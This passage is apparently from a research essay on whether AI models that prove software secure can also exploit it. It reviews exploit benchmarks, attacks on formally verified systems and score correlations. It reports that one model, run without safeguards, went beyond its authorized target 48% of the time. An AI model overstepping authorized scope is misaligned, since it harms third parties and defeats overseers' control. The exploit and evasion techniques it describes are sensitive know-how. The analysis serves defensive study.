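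One version of the server keeps the pairs in a linked list, where each entry also stores the location of the next. Flipping a bit in one of these locations makes the server read the list off by one cell and treat one of the attacker's numbers as a password. When it handles the next request, the server overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker knows. The attacker then sends that number and receives the secret, having made only ordinary requests.

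The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array. Dullien argues that flipping a bit there helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra requests would, or one chance in 430,000 of getting the secret. The proof is on paper and leaves two lemmas for the reader to check. Both versions implement the same ideal machine and face the same attacker, but only the linked list gives the attacker useful instructions.

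So exploitation is a building task. An exploit writer starts from the weird state where a bug hunter can stop. Faced with an undocumented instruction set, the writer has to work out what the instructions do while searching for a useful sequence of them. Complexity helps the attacker because it tends to supply more instructions. It also makes exploitability hard to judge, and Dullien lists flaws that much of the security community wrongly believed were useless to attackers. One, in the Apache web server, involved copying a negative number of bytes. Presumably people assumed, as with the copy routine above, that such an enormous copy could only cause a crash.

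### How much of this is the same skill?

Dullien's definitions are close to those used in verification. Saying which states are weird requires a map between the computer's states and the ideal machine's. A full correctness proof uses such a map to show that the program never enters a weird state. Proofs about compiled code, like those for the RISC-V libraries, also require an exact model of registers, memory and instructions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same knowledge among the things exploitation requires, and contrasts it with the source-level reasoning that most earlier security benchmarks test.

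But a proof uses this knowledge to show that the program never enters a weird state, so it doesn't need to follow what happens inside one. In the library project, the compiled-in checks crash the program at the first bad memory access they catch. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild their OSS-Fuzz programs without such checks, because nobody can exploit a program that stops at its first memory error. A system trained only on the library theorems would get no practice at the part of exploitation that comes after the error. It would still have learned in detail how the machine works, which would help it learn the rest.

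Exploit writers also need less certainty than provers. They can try something, look at the crash and adjust, and they don't have to understand the parts of the program the exploit never touches.

In early work on automatic exploits, the overlap was much more direct. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, built the first fully automatic system that went from a program to a working exploit, and they modeled part of the task as a verification problem. From 14 open-source projects it produced 16 exploits, two of them for previously unknown flaws. Sean Heelan, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, explains the logic of a similar approach from 2009. The tool asks an SMT solver for an input that satisfies two conditions:

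(the input follows this path to the crash) and (the result is what a successful exploit looks like)

A bounded model checker uses a solver to find an input that follows a path and breaks the specification, so only the second condition differs. But somebody has to decide in advance what a successful exploit looks like, and that decision takes much of the creative work. Heelan writes that the method works in some cases where defenses are weak, as on cheap internet-connected devices, but isn't generally a reasonable way to produce real-world exploits. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize earlier automatic systems, which often assumed a certain type of flaw, a fixed form of exploit or disabled defenses.

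### How far AI models get

Language models can work out for themselves how to get from a bug to control, and two benchmarks from May 2026 measure how well. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8's usual defenses were on, and each model had three attempts of up to 300 turns per flaw. Software checked the models' progress against 16 milestones. The table shows the number of flaws on which some of the models reached each stage.

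| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Reached beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

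Several models triggered more than half of the flaws but fully exploited none. Mythos Preview fully exploited about half of the flaws it triggered. In those exploits, it typically had limited control inside the sandbox by turn 60 but needed 110 to 200 turns to run its own code. GPT-5.5 also fully exploited one flaw when it worked through OpenAI's own coding tool. The models received the patch for each flaw, which shows where the mistake is, so the first column measures how well they trigger known flaws, not how well they find new ones.

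*ExploitGym* is larger, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, much like a prover's confirmed counterexample, and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. With the main defenses off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with the defenses on. Mythos Preview's total fell to 45, GPT-5.5's to 21 and GPT-5.4's to 3, and the four other models had no successes.

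An input that reveals a flaw can be far from a working attack. For one flaw in V8, GPT-5.4 started with an input that only triggered an internal check in a debugging version and caused a harmless error in the released version. GPT-5.4 found a way to corrupt memory with the same flaw and then run its own code, but it could not do so with the defenses on.

The strongest models also exploited flaws other than the one they were given. Including those successes, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times. In many of the runs that used a different flaw, the model noticed a more useful one nearby while studying the assigned one. Finding and exploiting flaws are separate skills in theory, but a general agent switches between them as needed.

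CyberGym tests a step that comes before exploitation, so the two can be compared. A model succeeds when it produces an input that reproduces a known flaw, usually by causing a crash. The first two CyberGym scores below come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a forum post that repeats Anthropic's figures, and the matching ExploitGym scores come from Wang and colleagues. The other scores come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

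| Model | CyberGym (reproducing) | ExploitGym (exploiting) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 1.7% | 64.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 17.5% | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 25.95% | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 39.5% | 46.1 |

The CyberGym score rose by a quarter between the two Claude models, while the ExploitGym score rose tenfold, though the gap in points hardly changed. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI made for security work, also improved proportionally more on ExploitGym, but the difference was smaller. It gained 4 points on CyberGym and nearly 14 on ExploitGym. CyberGym scores were already high and had less room to rise, so the larger gain on ExploitGym doesn't show that the extra training favored exploitation.

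The Claude and GPT rows are not comparable. Wang and colleagues' own result for GPT-5.5 was 13.4%, about half the figure in the table, so test conditions clearly matter a lot. The two benchmarks also contain different flaws, and some of those in *ExploitGym* may be impossible to exploit. Even a perfect exploiter might therefore score well below 100%, in which case part of the gap would be permanent.

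Later models have gone further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cautions that the 100% score combines milestones reached across five attempts at each flaw, and that the model received the patches and debugging tools. Astra may also have seen some of these flaws in training.

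OpenAI therefore built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws less than about three months old. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. These figures appear to count only cases where the model ran its own code, so part of the drop from 100% may come from stricter scoring. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it exploited unknown flaws in browsers with strong defenses. The gap between triggering and exploiting a flaw has therefore narrowed a lot since spring 2026, when most public models couldn't escape V8's sandbox.

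### Which flaws attackers use

Statistics on real attacks seem to show a much larger gap. The security company VulnCheck lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of flaws added to this list in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the figure was still about 1.4% in November, when VulnCheck's count of flaws published that year passed 100,000.

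Attackers pick flaws that are easy to reach and worth the trouble, so the other 98.6% aren't necessarily too hard to exploit. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run many websites and are usually open to the whole internet. An attacker who already has one way into a system also doesn't need to exploit its other flaws to get in.

Exploit code is also more common than attacks. VulnCheck (2026) found public exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, about a fifth of the total, but attackers had used only 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Much of the AI-written exploit code was broken or fake, so the share of flaws with a working exploit is less than a fifth, but probably still well above 1%.

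The share also depends on how many flaws people publish. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%, so the share fell. People often discover attacks months or years after a flaw is published, so some of the decline may disappear later. Defenders also use AI to find and fix many flaws before anyone attacks, which adds to the published total without giving attackers much.

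Other counts also show that exploitation is growing, but more slowly than discovery. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the increase to attackers quickly weaponizing selected high-risk flaws, not to a surge in previously unknown ones.

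Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. The recent surge in discoveries has not so far produced a similar surge in attacks. This suggests that attackers are held back less by the difficulty of finding flaws than by the later steps, or simply by their limited time and interest.

### What a prover would still lack

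A system that could only prove software secure wouldn't know how to turn a weird state into something useful to an attacker, or how to do so on a machine whose memory it can't see. It could develop both skills from the machine-level reasoning that some proofs already require. It would also have no experience of choosing victims, delivering an exploit, staying hidden or deciding what to steal, and it could hardly learn these from proofs, because theorems about a program don't cover them.

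General agents already have much of this. Anthropic reports that its engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. OpenAI ran a test that gave models difficult or impossible security tasks. When run without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, so it could evidently pick other targets unprompted. GPT-6 Astra never did this in the same test, though that reflects its behavior more than its ability.

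There is less evidence on complete attacks, because these tests end once the model has control, and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code also involved people. But the extra steps between finding a bug and carrying out an attack are a safeguard mainly against narrow provers, and Claude, Gemini and other general models, rather than narrow provers, wrote the large proofs of 2026.

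## Can an attacker beat a program that has been proved safe?

An attacker can sometimes beat such a program, usually without finding any mistake in the proof. A machine-checked proof establishes a conditional statement:

if the specification is right, the hardware behaves like the model, and the checker and all the surrounding code do their jobs, then the program is safe.

The trusted base is everything a proof assumes. The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from those assumptions. A prover normally takes them as given, while an attacker can look for one that is false. Proving gives little practice at this, so it is one offensive skill that an AI skilled only at proving might lack.

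### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

The most careful study of the problem predates AI provers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three programs that keep data consistent across several servers even when some crash. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. Over more than eight months, the researchers also looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none.

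An attacker could have used one of the bugs directly. A system called Verdi used spaces and line breaks to tell commands apart, but it didn't check whether a client had put a line break inside a command. So a client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command, and the server would run both commands. It would also send two replies where the client expected one, so later requests would get the wrong answers. The proof about Verdi's protocol was still correct, because the protocol faithfully processed both commands and the mistake was in the unverified code that passed them on.

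One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. If a reply gets lost and the client repeats a request, such as a payment, the server should not carry it out twice. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't mention it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

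IronFleet's build tool would accept any program after the prover crashed, because it stopped reading the verifier's output at the success message and missed a later line reporting the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can break its specification only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. An attacker should start with the connecting code, which is typically a few hundred lines long, because a single mistake there is enough.

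A fair amount of the work of finding such mistakes is mechanical, and defenders can do it too. The researchers built a testing kit that duplicated network packets, made disk operations fail, and checked that the verifier rejected false statements. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Another of their tools disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code and checked whether the proof still passed, which exposed the missing requirement.

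### Compilers, processors and clocks

Between the source code and the running program is a compiler, which translates one into the other. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves what a program does. It mistranslated this function:

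```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in parentheses is 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should always return 1. The version compiled by CompCert returned 0, which is what happens if the compiler treats −1 as an unsigned number, the same conversion that broke the copy routine. A mistake like this in a length check could make a program unsafe even though its source code was proved safe.

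That bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two others came from the machine model, which left out a limit of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with the offset −44,432, but the processor stores that offset in 16 bits, which can't go below −32,768. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, though they found some there in every other compiler they tested. In about six CPU-years of testing, they could not make CompCert's development version produce wrong code.

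Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries and for Signal, remove the need to trust the compiler. They still depend on a model of the machine and on assumptions about everything around the program. For example, the theorem Leip describes about an x86 program assumes that nothing outside the process interferes with it. On a real computer, a debugger with the right permissions could interfere.

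Models also usually leave out how long a program takes to run. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-byte secret, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so it can be proved correct. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the bytes one by one, in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of up to 2⁶⁴.

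Cryptographers guard against timing attacks by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that compilers can turn such code back into code that branches on the secret. He also acknowledges that his company, Cryspen, doesn't prove that its cryptography library, libcrux, resists these attacks once compiled.

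Processors can also leak data. When a program checks whether an index is below 64, a modern processor often guesses the answer and continues before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, the processor undoes the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small fast memory. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, used such traces to read data that the program's own checks should have protected. A proof that the program never reads out of bounds can be correct in a model where the processor doesn't guess, yet fail to rule out these attacks on a real processor.

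### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Anyone who accepts proofs from strangers also has to worry about bugs in the checker, as the eBPF checker with 13 bugs showed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a milder problem in Lean, involving a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Someone could therefore use Lean to "prove" that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction derive any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

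The trick works only if the proof uses a feature that accepts the result of running compiled code as a proof step. Lean lists this as an extra axiom, so a careful reader would notice it. The flaw wasn't in Lean's core, which checks the logical steps. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, so a model that reviews code well can already help find flaws in the code around a proof checker.

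### Attacks on verified code in 2026

In the clearest recent case, AI both wrote the proof and attacked the proved program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, its author removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code with fuzzers and other tools.

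After 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable for a library of this type. It did find two flaws elsewhere:

- The part that opens ZIP archives believed whatever size a file's header claimed. A 156-byte archive that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- If the claimed size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the Lean runtime added 24 bytes for its own use. The total wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read in as much as the file contained.

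The theorem was true the whole time. It concerned data that lean-zip had compressed itself, and an attacker would send something else.

Claude didn't know that the code had been verified, so it can't have reasoned about what the proof assumed. It attacked everything it could reach, and its attacks succeeded only on the parts the proof didn't cover. That weakens the idea that breaking verified software takes a special skill. Ordinary bug hunting may be enough when the unproved code is this easy to reach. Reading the theorem first would mainly have saved Claude the effort of attacking the verified part.

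The dispute over libcrux involves mistakes closer to the proofs. Its developer, Cryspen, has verified many of its modules, and in February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software, a rival company, disagreed in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal's newest encryption. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One of these was an incorrect specification of a multiplication, which made the proofs that relied on it unsound.

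Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which says Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, so neither side is neutral. But even Bhargavan's own history of HACL*, an older library that is part of Firefox and Linux, reports mistakes. In nine years, HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany 135,000 generated lines.

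Sometimes the gap is in the translation between program and proof. Libcrux's developers write in Rust and use a tool called hax to convert the code into a language for proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between the Rust program and the verified version. An attacker who understood these mismatches could look for a Rust program that is unsafe even though its converted version is safe.

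### When proofs are cheap, specifications are the hard part

As AI takes over the proving, people have more reason to worry about what it proves. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modeling. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expertise in both, but their examples are good.

Before proving anything about a queue that several parts of a program use at once, someone has to make choices that a checker can't. They have to decide whether the goal is memory safety, the right order of items or a guarantee that the queue never gets stuck, and whether to assume that a request for memory can fail.

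AI makes mistakes in both the model and the specification. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the textbook protocol, which had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real program.

Errors in a specification can be hard to spot. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to translate a deliberately wrong claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, and Lean accepts a proof of the false claim. A security theorem could likewise guarantee nothing, for instance if it covered only packets with a negative length. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's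 formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug report is easy to check, but the definitions and machine model behind a proof are hard to check. When proofs took years, readers could assume that experts wouldn't risk their reputations by spending that time on something trivial. That assumption fails if, as he guesses, AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by perhaps a thousand. He wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He credits the Anthropic and Google DeepMind projects with stating their limits.

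### Does specifying security mean thinking like an attacker?

If specifications are now the hard part, a good verifier may need the attacker's imagination after all. Secrecy is the best example. Whoever specifies "this program doesn't leak the key" has to decide what an attacker can observe. A common definition for timing attacks is:

for any two runs that differ only in the secret, the program takes the same branches and accesses the same memory addresses in the same order.

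Writing this definition requires knowing that branches and memory addresses affect timing, which people learned by studying attacks. But once the definition exists, a prover can apply it to any program without knowing why it matters. Bhargavan mentions existing tools that give guarantees against certain timing attacks. Nobody has to think like an attacker again until someone discovers a new kind of leak.

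Proving memory safety takes even less imagination, as the automatically generated theorems about the 123 libraries showed. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have done something similar for Rust's standard library. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, volunteers and researchers had been writing safety conditions by hand, but progress leveled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction of the library covered. The engineers' tool, Autoharness, sets up a verification problem for every eligible function and lets the inputs be anything, so it doesn't need a theory of what an attacker might try. But someone still has to state the condition when a function is safe only if its caller meets one, like the copy routine that needs n between 0 and 64.

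Writing a specification for a particular program may also require less thinking like an attacker than it seems to. A post on the blog Structure and Guarantees gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that says only that every output is positive. An attacker who could inject code into the service could make it output zero, which violates the specification. So a proof that every output is positive also rules out code injection, including by methods nobody has invented yet. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the injected code could do.

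This argument is strong against attacks that give the attacker complete freedom, but much weaker against smaller ones. If a bug made the service return another user's PIN, the service would still satisfy the specification, because the PIN is a positive number. The post concedes that people can overlook timing leaks. The argument also requires a proof that covers the whole path from the network to the output. Verdi's proof did not cover the whole path, and a client could inject commands.

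The two skills are therefore most closely tied when someone has to specify secrecy or access rules for an unfamiliar system. A model that only proves properties from a fixed list could do valuable work without being able to specify such rules, but its users would have to notice anything the list left out.

### Who gains if both sides have the skill?

Even if proving and attacking can't be separated, spreading both skills might still make software safer. The argument is that a proof ends the search for a whole class of flaws. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, starts from the surge in Firefox flaws found with AI, 423 of which Mozilla fixed in one month. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use the same models and need only one bug that Mozilla missed.

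A simple calculation supports the worry. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defenders find and fix 95 of them. If an attacker has the same 95% chance of finding each of the remaining five, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the defenders fix 99, the attacker still has a 95% chance of finding the last one. But a proof of memory safety rules out every flaw of that type within its scope, so even an attacker who gets better at finding bugs won't find one there.

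The usual reply is that proving large programs safe takes too much work. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from limited data that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length. Linux, at 40 million lines, is about 4,000 times as long as the seL4 kernel, so it would take 16 million times the effort. Even if experts could now verify seL4 in eight person-years, which is optimistic, Linux would take 128 million person-years. The essay predicted that AI would speed up proving by a factor of three to ten over the next few years, which looks too cautious after the xv6 project took about 0.6 person-years. But if effort does grow with the square of length, even a thousandfold speedup wouldn't make verifying Linux practical. The estimate relies heavily on seL4, whose proof covers full correctness, so the effort of proving only memory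 safety for separate libraries may grow much more slowly.

Developers also have to adopt the verified code. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for securing web connections, but few people use it, partly because applications written for the popular OpenSSL would need rewriting. Proofs are even harder to extend to old software. Banks and governments run a lot of COBOL, a language from 1959 with many incompatible versions, and an attempt in the 1990s to define it mathematically covered only 40% of it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes that philanthropists pay experts to secure systems whose makers lack the incentive, such as industrial controls and the software of small banks and hospitals. The need for such a proposal implies that proofs are not spreading to these systems without help.

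An attacker can use a bug the same day it turns up in a proof attempt, while the defender has to write a patch, prove the patched version and get every user to install it. The proof doesn't protect anyone still running the old version. So sharing the skill probably helps defenders most with widely used software that updates itself, such as browsers, and helps attackers most against old systems that hardly anyone maintains.

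Attackers can also go around the parts that defenders have secured. In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. An analysis by Runtime Verification found that every audited component on the blockchain had performed exactly as specified, and that the attackers had compromised the systems around them. Those components had been audited rather than proved, but proving that they met their specifications wouldn't have stopped the theft.

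## Do verification and offense scores rise together across models?

The correlation claim is that AI systems that are good at proving software secure are also good at attacking it. One way to check this is to test many models on both skills and see whether the same ones do well. Scores on both kinds of test have risen steeply since 2025, but few models have been tested on both skills, and those few have rarely been given the same tests.

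### How good models are at proving

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on eight real systems written in Rust, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Human experts had already proved most of this code correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust. The researchers picked 849 functions and lemmas (helper statements used in larger proofs), deleted their proofs and asked models to write new ones. The average task came with 498 lines of specification, and the average human proof was 54 lines long.

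Each model in the table worked in an ordinary coding agent and could run Verus as often as it liked.

| Model | Released | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |

Memorization probably explains little of this. The operating system, Atmosphere, was not yet public when the experiments began, and Opus 4.5 still proved 93% of its tasks.

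The models had help on 460 of the tasks, though, because they could see and use the statements of the lemmas in the human proof. When the researchers removed these lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and its cost rose to $52 per task. On the hardest project, a controller for clusters of servers, it proved only 41% of such tasks without the lemmas. Even with them, it failed 17% of that project's tasks, because it had trouble strengthening an invariant until every step of the program preserved it. IC3 did this in the earlier example when it added x ≥ 0 to y ≥ 1.

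All the code in this benchmark is correct and the specifications are fixed, so the scores measure skill at proving without also measuring skill at finding bugs.

In the vericoding benchmark, the model gets only a specification and has to write both the program and the proof. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports that the benchmark has 12,504 specifications, with 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. In 2025, models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an SMT solver, while Lean leaves more of the proof to the model, but the three sets of tasks also differ.

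The Lean score is now badly out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the better Lean specifications with newer models. Under conditions close to the original ones, with reasoning off and five attempts, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then turned reasoning on, let the model build on its earlier attempts and gave it a search tool for Lean's mathematics library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with 10 model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

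The test conditions changed the score far more than a new generation of models did. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini went from solving none of the tasks to 36.6%. Anyone who correlates published scores without matching the conditions will mostly compare how much help each tester gave the models.

Theorem, the company that worked on the 123 libraries, has measured progress on larger tasks. Its *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, describes translating 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean and proving the translations faithful. Frontier models translated and proved 97% of the statements without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.5 years to do the proofs without the models.

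Theorem also reports that verification speed doubled about every two months across seven models released from May to September 2026, which would be about a fourfold rise in four months. That is a short period for inferring a trend, and Theorem has an interest in finding one because it works on AI verification. Offense scores have risen quickly too, as GPT-6 Astra's results on recent browser flaws showed.

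### Models tested on both skills

Six models have usable scores for both verification and offense. The offense scores come from tests described earlier: Anthropic's 21 logic bugs, *ExploitBench*'s 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and *ExploitGym*'s 898 flaws. The vericoding scores are for 10 calls per task.

| Model | Verification | Offense |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% of VeruSAGE-Bench | Found 1 of 21 logic bugs |
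| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% of VeruSAGE-Bench | Found 5 of 21 logic bugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.4% of 423 Lean vericoding tasks | Triggered 5 of 41 V8 flaws |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% of 423 Lean vericoding tasks | Triggered 21 of 41 V8 flaws |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% of 423 Lean vericoding tasks | Exploited 54 of 898 flaws, main defenses off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 4,257 lemmas targeted in Iris, a Rocq library | Triggered 24 of 41 V8 flaws |

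This is far too little data to calculate a correlation. The only valid comparisons are between the models in the first two rows and between those in the next two, because only those pairs took the same tests. In both pairs, the model that was better at proving was also better at the offense task. If the two skills were unrelated, both pairs would still show this pattern one time in four. All four models also come from Anthropic, and in each pair one model is generally stronger.

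Better data would be fairly easy to get. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale, where the top step is full control over what the program does next. The proofs for the 123 libraries also started from OSS-Fuzz harnesses, so Anthropic could give several models the same libraries and score them on both tasks. It would need a buggy and a bug-free version of each library, because a model can't prove a buggy version safe or crash one that has no bugs.

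### Why a shared rise proves little

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so even a large table of scores would probably show a strong correlation between verification and offense. Mythos Preview scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on reproducing vulnerabilities. The blog post *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026) reports that it also scored higher on a mathematical olympiad (97.6% versus 42.3%) and on an ordinary programming test (93.9% versus 80.8%). The same general improvement could explain all three increases.

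Partial correlation is a way to separate out such a common cause. It estimates how strongly two scores would still be related among models of equal general ability. If r(V,O) is the correlation between verification and offense scores, and r(V,G) and r(O,G) are their correlations with general ability, then:

partial correlation = (r(V,O) − r(V,G) × r(O,G)) / √((1 − r(V,G)²) × (1 − r(O,G)²))

Here is an invented example. Suppose verification and offense scores correlate at 0.85, which looks impressive, and each correlates with general ability at 0.90. If general ability were the only link, we would expect the two scores to correlate at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The observed figure is only slightly higher, and the partial correlation is:

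(0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.21

Controlling for general ability therefore removes most of the correlation, and the remainder is sensitive to small changes in how strongly the two scores correlate with general ability. If those correlations were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be about 0.02, and if they were 0.88, it would be about 0.34. Nobody can measure general ability accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

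Twelve models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.21 would run from about −0.45 to 0.72. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 0.21 from zero, a study would need about 175 independent models. Successive models from one company share training data and methods, so each adds less information than an independent model would.

Proof tests can also become too easy. Once several models score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which model is better at writing proofs, however much their offense scores differ.

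A strong prover may be unsafe to release even if the partial correlation is low. A low value would suggest that proving and attacking have little in common beyond general ability. But if proving real code safe takes a lot of general ability, and that ability also makes a model good at attacking, strong provers will still tend to be strong attackers. The plain correlation is more useful for predicting what the next general model can do, while the partial correlation matters more to a developer who hopes to build a prover with much less general ability.

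One piece of evidence suggests that general ability isn't the full explanation. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities and of mathematical results had both sped up. But it found no comparable change in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, such as speeding up matrix multiplication or compressing text. If better models sped up all technical work equally, progress on these efforts should have sped up too.

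Mathematics and bug finding may share something that optimization lacks, but the pattern could have other explanations. Only two of the seven series include records that language models helped set, so people may have used models less for the others. Optimization records also get harder to beat as they approach any limit, while plenty of bugs remain unfound. And proving new mathematics is a different task from proving that a program is safe.

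### Models that might break the pattern

If any models are much better at proving than at attacking, they are probably the ones trained specifically to write proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes some of them. DeepSeek-Prover learned by writing Lean proofs and getting feedback from Lean's checker. Goedel-Prover started from the proofs in Lean's mathematics library and made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. Harmonic's Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mistral's Leanstral is another model for Lean.

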